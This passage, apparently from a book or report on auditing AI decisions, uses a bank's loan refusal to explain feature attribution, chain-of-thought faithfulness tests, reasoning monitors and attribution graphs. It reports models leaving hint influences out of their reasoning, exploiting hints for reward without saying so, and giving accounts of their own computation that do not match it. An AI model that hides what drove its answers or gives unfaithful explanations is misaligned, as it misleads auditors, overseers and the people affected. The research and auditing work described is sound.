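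An auditor who also has the deployment records can read the full prompt, delete the suspicious passage and run the application again. Without those records, the auditor could ask the model for its reasons, but the reply would be another output, and the auditor would need separate evidence that it was reliable.

### Explanations fitted to the answers

Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, try to summarize how much each input contributed to a particular decision. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, preferably outputs that give a probability rather than just a label such as "Refuse".

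LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the loan application, sends them to the model and fits a simple linear formula to the answers. The experiments in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) used 100 copies for each example. The formula might add two percentage points to the probability of refusal for every additional point of the debt ratio. It is a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. It describes the model's answers to similar applications but, like ProPublica's imitation of COMPAS, may not describe how the model reaches them.

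SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The "players" here are the inputs. The method compares the applicant with a baseline, which is often the average over the training data. To keep the arithmetic short, take a single baseline applicant with low debts and a long time in the job, whom the model would refuse with a probability of 10%. The model gives these probabilities as the auditor swaps in the real applicant's details:

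| Debts | Time in job | Probability of refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 10% |
| Applicant's | Baseline | 30% |
| Baseline | Applicant's | 20% |
| Applicant's | Applicant's | 80% |

The effect of the debts depends on the order of the swaps. If the debts come first, they raise the probability from 10% to 30%, or by 20 points. If they come after the time in the job, they raise it from 20% to 80%, or by 60 points. The Shapley value is the average over both orders:

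$$\text{debts} = \frac{20 + 60}{2} = 40 \qquad \text{time in job} = \frac{10 + 50}{2} = 30$$

Together these values account for the whole 70-point difference between the applicant and the baseline. But the applicant could easily misread the value of 40 for her debts as the number of points by which lower debts would reduce her probability of refusal. According to the table, lowering her debts to the baseline would reduce it by 60 points, from 80% to 20%. If she wants to know the effect of that change, a single query is more useful than the Shapley value.

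The number of combinations doubles with each added input, so software usually works from a sample of them. Someone also has to choose values for the details that have not yet been swapped in. One version of SHAP uses values that are typical given the details already known. Bilodeau and colleagues cite earlier work showing that this version can give a lot of credit to inputs the model ignores. The income model from the city example shows how. Say half of the applicants live in the north and have high incomes. Before anything is known about an applicant, the chance of approval is 50%. Learning that she lives in the north raises it to 100%, because northerners in this city always earn enough, and her income then adds nothing. If her income is revealed first, it adds 50 points and her postcode adds nothing. Averaging the two orders gives each input a value of 25, although the model never uses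 the postcode.

### What such explanations cannot guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues proved that this kind of misreading is not limited to a few unlucky examples. Their theorem covers every attribution method with two properties, which SHAP and another common method, Integrated Gradients, both have:

- The method is complete, meaning that the values of all inputs add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline.
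- The method is linear. If the model simply adds up a separate function of each input, then each input gets the value it would have got if its function were the whole model.

The theorem also depends on two assumptions. The baseline must include cases outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. And the class of possible models must include models that behave in a given way near the applicant but follow different straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ordinary neural networks of reasonable size can do.

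Under these conditions, any test that uses only an input's attribution value to decide between two ways the model might respond to small changes in that input does no better than guessing in the worst case. If the test always detects at least 90% of the models that respond one way, it raises a false alarm at least 90% of the time for some models that respond the other way.

An attribution that satisfies completeness may not tell an applicant how a small change in her income would affect her chance of approval. Suppose income is the model's only input. Completeness then requires income's attribution to equal the model's output for her minus its average output over the baseline. If the output is a 60% chance of approval and the average is 20%, the attribution is 40 points, even if the model's output is flat around her income and a small raise would do nothing for her. If another model also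 gives her 60% but has an average of 60%, the attribution is zero, even if her chances rise steeply with each additional euro. In both cases, the attribution depends on the model's outputs for people whose incomes are far from hers.

The theorem covers the worst case within a broad class of models, and SHAP and the other methods it applies to still work well for a purely linear model. It does not apply to LIME. So Bilodeau and colleagues also tested neural networks trained on real data, including a set of credit approvals. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted how the model's output would change. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as random guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and other local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than chance on images.

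One recommended approach is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model about it directly and repeatedly. This comes with a guarantee if there is a limit on how sharply the model's output can change. In one example with ten inputs, about 20,000 queries detect more than 90% of models whose output moves by over 1% when the inputs change by 5%, with no false alarms. However, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the approach is better suited to a model that reads a loan form than to one that reads a long prompt.

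### Outcomes and reasons in law

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors should not rely on black-box audits when the stakes call for close scrutiny. Language models accept so many inputs that auditors can test only a few, chosen by rules of thumb, and that choice can bias the result. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without correcting the underlying flaw. A finite number of queries can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out without further assumptions.

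They use sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate what inside access could add. An auditor might worry that a model answers conservatives and liberals differently. An outside auditor can only collect examples in which it does not, but one with inside access could check whether the model's activations distinguish between the two groups at all. If they do not, the model has no basis for treating the groups differently. The same check would be less useful for the mortgage model that Tripathy and Buckmann studied, because its activations distinguished between the groups but its decisions showed no disparity. A positive result there would have been a reason to investigate further, not evidence of discrimination. Direct comparisons of auditors with different levels of access offer better evidence of how much inside access helps in practice.

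*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that evidence from other kinds of access is less conclusive than evidence from querying. Models trained on the same data can behave quite differently, so an auditor who has only the data cannot tell what the finished model does. Outside tests also work on different kinds of systems without modification and do not expose trade secrets.

Laws often focus on outcomes. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual bias audit of automated tools for hiring and promotion. The city's 2023 rules require auditors to calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most-selected group, so if a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. An auditor can calculate this without knowing how the tool works. The rules require the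 auditor to query the tool only if there is too little data from real use.

Casper and colleagues write that people harmed by automated decisions in the European Union may have a right to an explanation. They also quote a report in which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology expects an explanation to reflect the actual reason for an output or the process behind it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* acknowledges that black-box audits may not provide what legal recourse requires and do not reveal a developer's intentions.

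An auditor could take the application of the woman the first bank refused and lower the debt payments on it in small steps until the model's answer changed. The bank could then truthfully tell her that the model would have approved her if her debt payments had been €1,190 a month instead of €1,350. She could act on that, even though it doesn't explain how the model used the figure.

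## Whether a model's written reasoning can serve as the trace

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the bank's model did so, its reply to the loan application might begin: "Monthly debts of €1,350 are 45% of income, above the 40% limit. The applicant has held her job for only 20 months." A loan officer could check each step against the lending policy. This written reasoning is the language-model output that most resembles the decision tree's trace, and many specialists treat it as a trace. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems treated chain of thought as a way to make models interpretable.

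The written reasoning is worth taking seriously because it is part of the input to the verdict, so the verdict can depend on it. Writing also makes longer calculations possible. In a model with 32 layers, a result that first appears in layer 20 can feed only the 12 layers above it. Once the model has written that result down, for example as "45%", it becomes input to the next pass, where all 32 layers can use it.

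But the model can compute its verdict without relying on the written reasoning. A single forward pass does a lot of computation, which may be enough for an easy verdict. The model might compute "Refuse" as it processes the end of the application, perhaps because of the surname, and then write sentences that fit that verdict. Attention also gives later steps access to the activations at earlier positions, which can carry information that the written words do not.

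### Plausible, faithful or useful for monitoring

A chain of thought is plausible if it reads like a sensible route to the answer, and faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. Nobody can judge faithfulness from the text alone. A chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it is incomplete. If a loan applicant's surname appears in the model's reasoning whenever it affects the decision, an auditor can use that reasoning to look for discrimination, even if it leaves out how the model weighed the size of the loan.

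Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which a readable text can be unfaithful, and a test for each:

- The text may justify an answer that the model had already settled on. To detect this, researchers plant something in the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it.
- The model may need the extra forward passes that come with writing, while the words do not reflect what those passes compute. Researchers edit or delete parts of the text and see whether the answer changes as expected.
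- The text may carry hidden information in its choice or order of words. Researchers reword it without changing the apparent meaning and see whether the model's performance drops.

No single test detects all three problems. According to Davies and Bearman, no leading developer publishes results from a full set of such tests.

### Planting a hint

The first kind of test is the most common. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, carried it out as follows:

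1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a claim that a Stanford professor believes the answer is D.
3. If the answer changes from B to D, count the hint as having influenced it. Set all other cases aside.
4. Have another language model read the reasoning and judge whether it acknowledges the hint.

The second and third steps are a controlled experiment like the one with the applicant's surname. They identify one cause of the answer, and the last step checks whether the reasoning mentions it.

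Young followed the design of Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which Chen and colleagues used six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it only 25% of the time, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so brevity does not explain the omissions. Models that had learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned this in their reasoning less than 2% of the time.

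Young's own tests of 12 open-weight models on 498 questions produced higher rates. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint for 7,161 of them, or 69.7%. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. It was 79.4% when the hint was a supposedly stolen answer key, but only 35.5% when the hint was a claim that the model had chosen a particular option in an earlier conversation.

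These percentages depend heavily on the judge. A second procedure, which searched for key phrases before consulting a panel of judges, gave an overall rate of 82.6% for the same 10,276 cases. For DeepSeek-R1, Young measured 74.8%, almost twice the figure in Anthropic's study. Young suggests that more explicit hints, changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgment may explain the difference. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work…* also failed to reproduce the original figure. It found that an older judge model, Claude 3 Opus, rated the same texts as much less faithful than a newer judge did, and that the older model's ratings came close to the 2025 figure. No independent labels exist to show which judge is right.

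An automated research system built at Redwood Research carried out that rerun on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Anthropic had written in several 2025 safety reports that its newer models used hints too rarely for the test to work. In the rerun, they still followed hints, though less often than older models. The GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints fairly often and rarely mentioned them.

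All 30 models acknowledged wrong hints more often than correct ones. Part of the gap arose because models sometimes solved a question on a second attempt without needing the hint. Excluding such questions reduced the median gap from 34 percentage points to 19. Tests that use only wrong hints, as Young's did, may therefore overestimate how often a model mentions an influence that led it to a correct answer.

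Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text cannot describe everything that happens in a network, so it must omit some causes. In some of the models they tested, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. When the models were allowed to write more, a larger share of their texts mentioned the hint, as much as 90% in some settings. This is a fair defence of the models, but it does little to help an auditor who wants to know about one particular cause. If the surname influenced the refusal and the reasoning does not mention it, the auditor is misled whether the text counts as unfaithful or incomplete.

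Checking every sentence might not reveal the omission either. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* points out that a model repeatedly chooses which proposition to write next, and that hidden information can influence each choice. The surname could make the bank's model more likely to mention the 20 months in the job than the clean payment record. Both facts are true, and the resulting argument for refusal would contain no error.

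The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary yes-or-no questions. One sign of unfaithfulness was giving the same answer to two contradictory questions, with different reasoning each time. For instance, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether applicant A is a greater risk than B and when asked whether B is a greater risk than A. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful, but not entirely so.

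### Cutting the reasoning short

If a model uses its written reasoning to compute its answer, damaging that reasoning should change the answer. Lanham and colleagues tested this in 2023 by cutting chains of thought short and inserting mistakes. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models could still reach the correct answer, although Young notes that the effect varied a lot between tasks.

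In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used truncation to find out when a model settles on its answer. They stopped DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B at various points in their reasoning and made them answer immediately. They also trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict the final answer from the activations up to that point. Finally, they used another language model to judge whether the same unfinished text had indicated an answer yet.

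On fairly easy questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers and the probes matched the final answer long before the text revealed it, while the models kept writing as if they were still deliberating. On graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the probes' and the text reader's rates of improvement was 0.417 on the easy questions and only 0.012 on the hard ones. The contrast was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227.

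A model could use the extra text to check an answer it has already found. Boppana and colleagues found that passages in which a model backtracks or has a sudden realisation occurred almost only in responses where the probes showed large shifts. Even so, stopping the response as soon as a probe was confident cut up to 80% of the tokens on the easy questions, with similar accuracy, so most of that text was not needed for the answer. Applying the bank's lending rules is probably closer to answering the easy questions than to answering graduate-level science questions, which is a reason to be cautious about the reasoning that comes with a loan refusal.

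### Comparing the text with the computation

An auditor with white-box access can try to compare the written reasoning with what happened inside the model. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a detector for this, CIE-Scorer, and tested it on one small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For a few important tokens in each sentence, the detector traces which internal features contributed to the model's prediction, then uses the results to map how the sentences relate to one another. It builds a second map from the model's representation of the sentences as written. The more the two maps differ, the more likely the detector is to label the reasoning unfaithful.

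The table compares it with a language model that judges only the text and with CRV, an earlier method that traces every token. The first number is accuracy in per cent, and the second is the F1 score, which is high only if a method catches most unfaithful texts and raises few false alarms.

| Questions | Judge that reads the text | CRV | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 52.9 / 59.4 | Ran out of memory | 69.0 / 60.8 |
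| Facts | 61.1 / 67.3 | 68.0 / 66.7 | 78.0 / 71.5 |
| Mathematics | 73.7 / 70.3 | 63.0 / 62.8 | 77.0 / 72.8 |
| Biology | 70.2 / 69.2 | Ran out of memory | 78.0 / 79.7 |

Internal evidence seems to help, but the best detector misclassifies between about a fifth and a third of the texts. (The scores for mathematics and biology are largely swapped in another table in the paper.) The benchmark's labels are also uncertain, because human annotators assigned them from visible signs of unfaithfulness without knowing what the model had computed. The scores therefore measure agreement with human opinion about the texts. Detectors also transferred poorly between mathematics and other subjects, so an auditor could not assume that one would work on loan decisions.

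### When the task is too hard to do silently

The planted hints in most of these tests are easy to use. A model can process "the answer is D" in a single forward pass, so it doesn't have to write about it. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) argues that the behaviour people most want to catch, such as planning sabotage, is complex enough that models will probably have to work through it in writing.

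METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this with clues of varying difficulty. It gave two Claude models and one Qwen model mathematics problems that they had failed ten times out of ten, along with a clue to the answer. One of the harder clues gave the answer as the number of characters in a Latin phrase plus 4,002. The phrase has 54 characters, so the answer is 4,056, but a model will struggle to work this out without writing out steps. In 21,272 runs with clues that the models could not use without written reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue.

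This result depends on a relaxed definition of faithfulness. Suppose the clue is "7 + 8 × 2" and the model writes that it saw these numbers in a dream, then works out 23. METR counts this as faithful under the relaxed definition because the model shows the steps. The models often failed a strict definition, which requires them to acknowledge the clue, even when the clues were hard. The strict definition matters more to an investigator who wants to know where the numbers came from.

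For monitoring, the relaxed standard may be enough. METR had another model, OpenAI's o3, read the reasoning without seeing the prompt and decide whether the answer came from a clue. o3 caught 99.3% of the cases in which a clue was used and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. That false-alarm rate would be a burden if the behaviour were rare. With 100 cases among 100,000 runs, o3 would catch about 99 but also raise about 3,800 false alarms. METR also had to use what it calls a rather unnatural prompt to get the models to use the clues reliably, which may have made them more likely to mention the clues.

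A more recent replication supports the main finding. Dhoot (2026), in *LLM CoTs remain monitorable…*, tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Simple hints raised the rate at which models chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint by 3 percentage points for the least affected models and 38 for GPT-5.5. With hints that required a calculation, the increase was at most 5 points. One such hint gave the answer as the remainder when X + D is divided by 4, with letters numbered from A = 0. Since 23 + 3 = 26, the remainder is 2, which corresponds to C. When models followed these hints, they generally worked them out in the text. The experiment cannot show whether models ignored the other hard hints because they could not solve them or because they were less inclined to use them.

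Which tasks require written reasoning depends on the model. Most of the models Dhoot tested needed it to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did not. As models learn to do more in a single pass, fewer tasks will require them to write their reasoning down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

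Even reasoning that a model has to write down may be hard to read. Davies and Bearman cite research in which advanced models drifted from standard English and used words in unnatural ways. In a recent report on misbehaving agents, OpenAI printed plain-language "translations" next to excerpts from the agents' reasoning.

### When outsiders see only a summary

The bank may never see the raw reasoning. In the rerun on 30 models, recent Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models tested exposed only a summary of it. According to Davies and Bearman, developers withhold the raw text because competitors could train their own models on it and because it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer omits.

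An auditor who has only a summary and finds no mention of the surname cannot tell whether the model's reasoning left it out or the summary did. The hint tests have the same problem. The low scores of the GPT-5.6 models are not comparable with those of models whose full reasoning is visible, and some of the omissions that Dhoot found in GPT-5.5 may come from the summaries. An auditor also cannot run the editing tests, because cutting short or rewording the reasoning requires its full text.

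Young's results show that a model's final answer can omit influences that its reasoning mentions. A rough keyword search found mentions of the hint that had changed the answer in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts, but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS 120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A final answer is not a summary of the reasoning, but an auditor who had only GPT-OSS 120B's answers would have concluded that it never acknowledged a hint.

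Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give qualified outsiders, such as government bodies and accredited researchers, access to the raw reasoning under agreed terms. They note that METR has already received such access for a pilot assessment. Without such access, outsiders cannot reproduce the scores that developers publish about their own models' reasoning. An ordinary customer is in an even weaker position. If the bank rents a closed model, it never receives the raw reasoning, so the applicant's file will contain at most the summary.

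## Following a computation inside the model

An auditor with white-box access can study the computation itself without relying on what the model writes about it. Changing one detail of the loan application and resending it showed what the refusal depended on, and the auditor can run the same kind of experiment on the numbers inside the model. In the simplest version, activation patching, the auditor copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes.

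### Copying a value from one run to another

Suppose the auditor has two versions of the application that differ only in the monthly debt payments, which are €1,350 in the real version and €1,000 in the altered one. The auditor measures the result by subtracting the score for "Approve" from the score for "Refuse", so a positive number means a refusal.

1. Run the real application, called the clean prompt, and save all the activations. The score difference is 3.
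2. Run the altered application, called the corrupted prompt. The difference is −1, so the model approves.
3. Run the altered application again, but overwrite one activation with the value saved in step 1. It might be the output of one attention head in layer 14, at the last token. The model computes everything downstream from the new value, and the difference is now 2.

The usual summary is the fraction of the original gap that the copied value restores:

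$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}} = \frac{2 - (-1)}{3 - (-1)} = 0.75$$

Recovery is 0 if the copied value made no difference and 1 if it restored the whole gap. Here, it restored three quarters of the gap and turned the approval back into a refusal, although the prompt still gave the debts as €1,000. The copied value was the only change between the second and third runs, so this head's output must depend on the debt figure and affect the verdict.

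The auditor cannot tell from this experiment what the head's output represents, which could be a debt ratio above 40% or just a large number somewhere in the application. To distinguish these, the auditor could lower the ratio by raising the income instead of lowering the debts, so that the debt figure stays the same. A high recovery can also be trivial. If the auditor copies the whole vector at the last token after the last layer, the recovery is always 1, because the model computes its scores from that vector alone.

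A recovery of 0.75 does not mean that the head is responsible for 75% of the decision, because recoveries for different activations need not add up to 1. If two heads both pass on the debt figure and either is enough for a refusal, each could have a recovery close to 1. In the reverse experiment, where the auditor copies a value from the altered run into the real one, each head might appear irrelevant because the other still passes on the debt figure. And since the surname is the same in both prompts, neither experiment can show whether it also counted against the applicant.

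Patching is also slow, because each activation the auditor tests requires another forward pass. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have automated the search and can approximate it with less computation. These methods can locate the parts of a model that matter for a task, but a person still has to work out what each part does.

### Building an attribution graph

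Ameisen and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, wanted to map a whole computation at once, in units people can understand. Individual neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. They therefore used features, which are patterns in the activations that each correspond at least roughly to one concept. The resulting map, called an attribution graph, shows which features influenced other features or the output on a single prompt.

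To find the features, the researchers train a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's MLP blocks. It receives the same vectors as the MLPs and has to reproduce their outputs, but with only a few of its features active at a time. In their "cross-layer" version, a feature reads from one layer and can write to that layer and all later ones. In slightly simplified notation, the feature activations at layer ℓ and the imitated MLP output are

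$$a_\ell = \text{JumpReLU}(E_\ell\, x_\ell)$$

$$\hat{y}_\ell = D_{1\to\ell}\, a_1 + D_{2\to\ell}\, a_2 + \dots + D_{\ell\to\ell}\, a_\ell$$

Here *x* is the residual stream, the matrix *E* determines what each feature responds to, and the matrices *D* determine what each active feature adds to the output. JumpReLU leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Training adjusts the matrices to make the following sum as small as possible:

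$$\sum_\ell \lVert \hat{y}_\ell - y_\ell \rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{features } i} \tanh\!\left(c\, \lVert D_i \rVert\, a_i\right)$$

The first part measures how far the imitation is from the real MLP outputs, *y*. The second part penalises feature activity. Because tanh starts at zero and levels off at one, this part roughly counts the active features, and λ sets the size of the penalty for each one. The constant *c* controls how soon that penalty levels off.

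Ameisen and colleagues trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. The largest for Haiku had 30 million, with an average of 235 active per token. The researchers labelled features by reading the texts that activated them most and looking at the words they made the model more likely to output.

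The imitation is imperfect, so the next step is to calculate by how much it misses on the prompt under study and to add this error back as a constant:

$$y_\ell = \hat{y}_\ell + \text{error}_\ell$$

With the errors included, the output matches the original model's exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare it to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

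The researchers then freeze the attention weightings at the values they had in the original run. They do the same with normalisation, the step in which the model divides a vector by a measure of its size. After that, each feature's input is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, words in the prompt and error terms. The contribution of a source feature *s* to a target feature *t* is the weight of the edge between them:

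$$A_{s\to t} = a_s \times w_{s\to t}$$

The activation *a* is how strongly the source is active, and *w* is how much the target's input would rise for each unit of it. To calculate *w*, the software adds up all the direct routes from the source to the target:

$$w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell} d_{s,\ell}^{\,T}\; J_{\ell\to t}\; u_t$$

The sum runs over the layers that the source writes to before the target reads. The source writes the vector *d* at layer ℓ, and *u* is the pattern the target responds to. The matrix *J* represents the path between them through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads.

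Suppose a target feature for "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9" has a threshold of 2. A feature for "ends in 6" has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 1.5. A feature for "ends in 9" has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 1.2. An error term adds 0.3. The total is 3, so the target feature is active, and half of its input comes from "ends in 6". If either number feature were missing, the total would fall below the threshold.

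Real graphs have too many edges to read, so software prunes the less influential ones, and the researchers group features with similar roles by hand. They then test the result on the original model. Typically they set the features in a group to the negative of their normal values and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

These tests are easier to pass than they sound. Because the researchers freeze attention during the test, direct effects of one feature on another are almost certain to agree with the graph. The evidence comes mainly from effects further along the chain, especially changes in the model's answer. The researchers also usually tried the intervention over different ranges of layers and used the range with the largest effect. A successful test therefore supports the rough outline of a mechanism more than its details.

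### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

One of the simplest published graphs shows how Haiku completes "calc: 36+59=" with 95. Several paths run in parallel. One handles only the last digits. Its features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Other paths estimate the size of the answer. In one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for "the sum is near 92". Together, the paths lead to 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

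The feature for the combination of 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such an intermediate step. Before the threshold applies, a feature that reads two digits separately has an input *f* that is a sum of one term for each digit, so

$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. But if its input is above the threshold for both of these, it must also be above the threshold for at least one of 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. So no feature can recognise every sum of 5 directly from the separate digits without also responding to other sums.

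When the researchers suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path collapsed, the estimates of size stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98, as expected if it had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. But suppressing "ends in 9" gave 91, not the 92 that the same logic predicts. Suppressing the features for approximate size weakened the estimate but did not affect the last-digit path. On the whole, the model has separate paths, as the graph indicates, but the graph cannot predict every answer.

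In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Haiku how it had got 95. It replied with the method taught in school, saying that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph contains an estimate of the whole sum that hardly changes when the last-digit path fails. If the model had carried the 1, the tens digit would have depended on the result for the ones. Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model reached 95 in this conversation and found the same set of features, so asking about the method had not changed the calculation.

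"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" suggests that Claude 3.5 Haiku learned to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process. Haiku gave its explanation after its answer, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer, as a chain of thought written beforehand can. Likewise, if a bank asks its model to justify a refusal already made, the justification cannot have contributed to the refusal.

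The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a list of academic references where the model was about to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

In a competing account, Goodfire, an interpretability company, describes addition as a set of parallel sums on circles instead of entries in a table.

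### Decisions with a hidden middle step

Intervening on labelled features can test a claim about what a step means, which plain patching cannot do. Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Its graph has intermediate features for Texas, although the prompt never mentions Texas. Lindsey and colleagues ran a second prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin that bypassed Texas, so the Texas step was only part of the mechanism.

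A medical example is closer to what an auditor of loan decisions would want. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with abdominal pain, a headache, high blood pressure and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. Haiku chose visual disturbances. The prompt did not name preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but in the graph the facts about the patient led to features for it, and those led to features for its symptoms. The pregnancy contributed most to the diagnosis, followed by the blood pressure. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's first choice became decreased appetite, which would point to a problem with the bile ducts or gallbladder.

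A comparable graph for the loan would rank the debt ratio, the time in the job and perhaps the surname by how much each contributed to "Refuse". Lindsey and colleagues stress that the medical case was simple, with textbook symptoms, and that many other features were active. They estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter.

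### How closely the graphs match the model

Ameisen and colleagues measured the quality of their transcoders and graphs in several ways, mostly on the 18-layer research model:

| Measure | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Same next token as the original, without error terms | 18-layer model | About 50% |
| Reconstruction error of the largest transcoder | 18-layer model | 11.5% |
| Reconstruction error of the largest transcoder | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 21.7% |
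| Completeness score of an example graph | 18-layer model | 0.80 |
| Replacement score of the same graph | 18-layer model | 0.61 |
| Correlation between predicted and actual effects of removing a feature (20 prompts) | Not specified | 0.72 |

The 50% figure covers only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, a deliberately difficult selection, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. Still, the transcoder alone is clearly not a substitute for the model. The graphs depend on error terms to make up the difference, and the larger reconstruction error for Haiku, the commercial model, suggests that its graphs are missing more.

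The completeness score measures how much of the input to the graph's important nodes comes from features and words instead of error terms. The stricter replacement score measures how much of the influence on the output someone can trace all the way back to words in the prompt. It is lower because errors accumulate along a path. If a fifth of the input at every step came from errors, a two-step path would retain 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the influence and a three-step path 51%. In the example graph, which explains why the model completed a sentence about patent examiners with "telephone", about 39% of the influence on the answer has no traceable origin.

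Shorter paths therefore make better traces, which is the main advantage of letting features write to several layers. With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, the same graph had a replacement score of only 0.37. On a prompt about Copenhagen, the ordinary version produced a chain of seven features that all represented Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version merged them into features in layer 1. But merging can misrepresent the model. In this example, the cross-layer graph does not show that Copenhagen features also activated a Denmark feature, or that features for the two places then reinforced each other.

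The 0.72 is a rank correlation, where 1 would mean that the graph put all the effects in the right order. That is high enough to help choose which features to investigate. But the effects of an intervention become harder to predict over more layers. One layer after an intervention, the transcoder-based copy and the original changed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean the same direction). Over further layers the discrepancies compounded, and the predicted size of the effects could be very wrong. Larger transcoders did slightly worse on direction and clearly worse on size.

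### Where the trail breaks

Freezing attention simplifies the arithmetic, but the resulting graph shows only what information moves between positions, not why it moves. For example, Haiku correctly answered a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, choosing option B, 1945, over 1776 and 1865. In the graph, the answer "B" came from features connected with the letter B in the prompt. The graph left out the interesting step, which was how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

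Ameisen and colleagues call their graphs "essentially useless" in many cases like this one. The gap could also matter for the loan, because the debt figure reaches the verdict only through attention. A graph might show that the debts contributed to the refusal, but not why the model gave them so much more weight than the clean payment record.

The trail can also end at an error term, which affects later features but has no inputs or meaning in the graph. In an extreme published example, someone asked Haiku to write a program that searches for passwords, scrambling the letters and capitals to disguise the request. Haiku refused. On the scrambled words, almost all the nodes in the graph were error terms, and the researchers could not find out what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder had seen little text of this kind in training. This is a weakness in an audit tool, since strange inputs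 are often the ones that need investigating.

A third gap is that the graphs show only active features, while an answer can depend on a feature that something else has switched off. In Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model confidently makes up a fact about someone, a researcher has to find out why the "can't answer" features were inactive, but the graph omits them. Ameisen and colleagues worked around this by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about an invented Michael Batkin and studying the features active in at least one of the two. An auditor who does not yet have a theory would not know which comparison to make.

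### Explaining where attention goes
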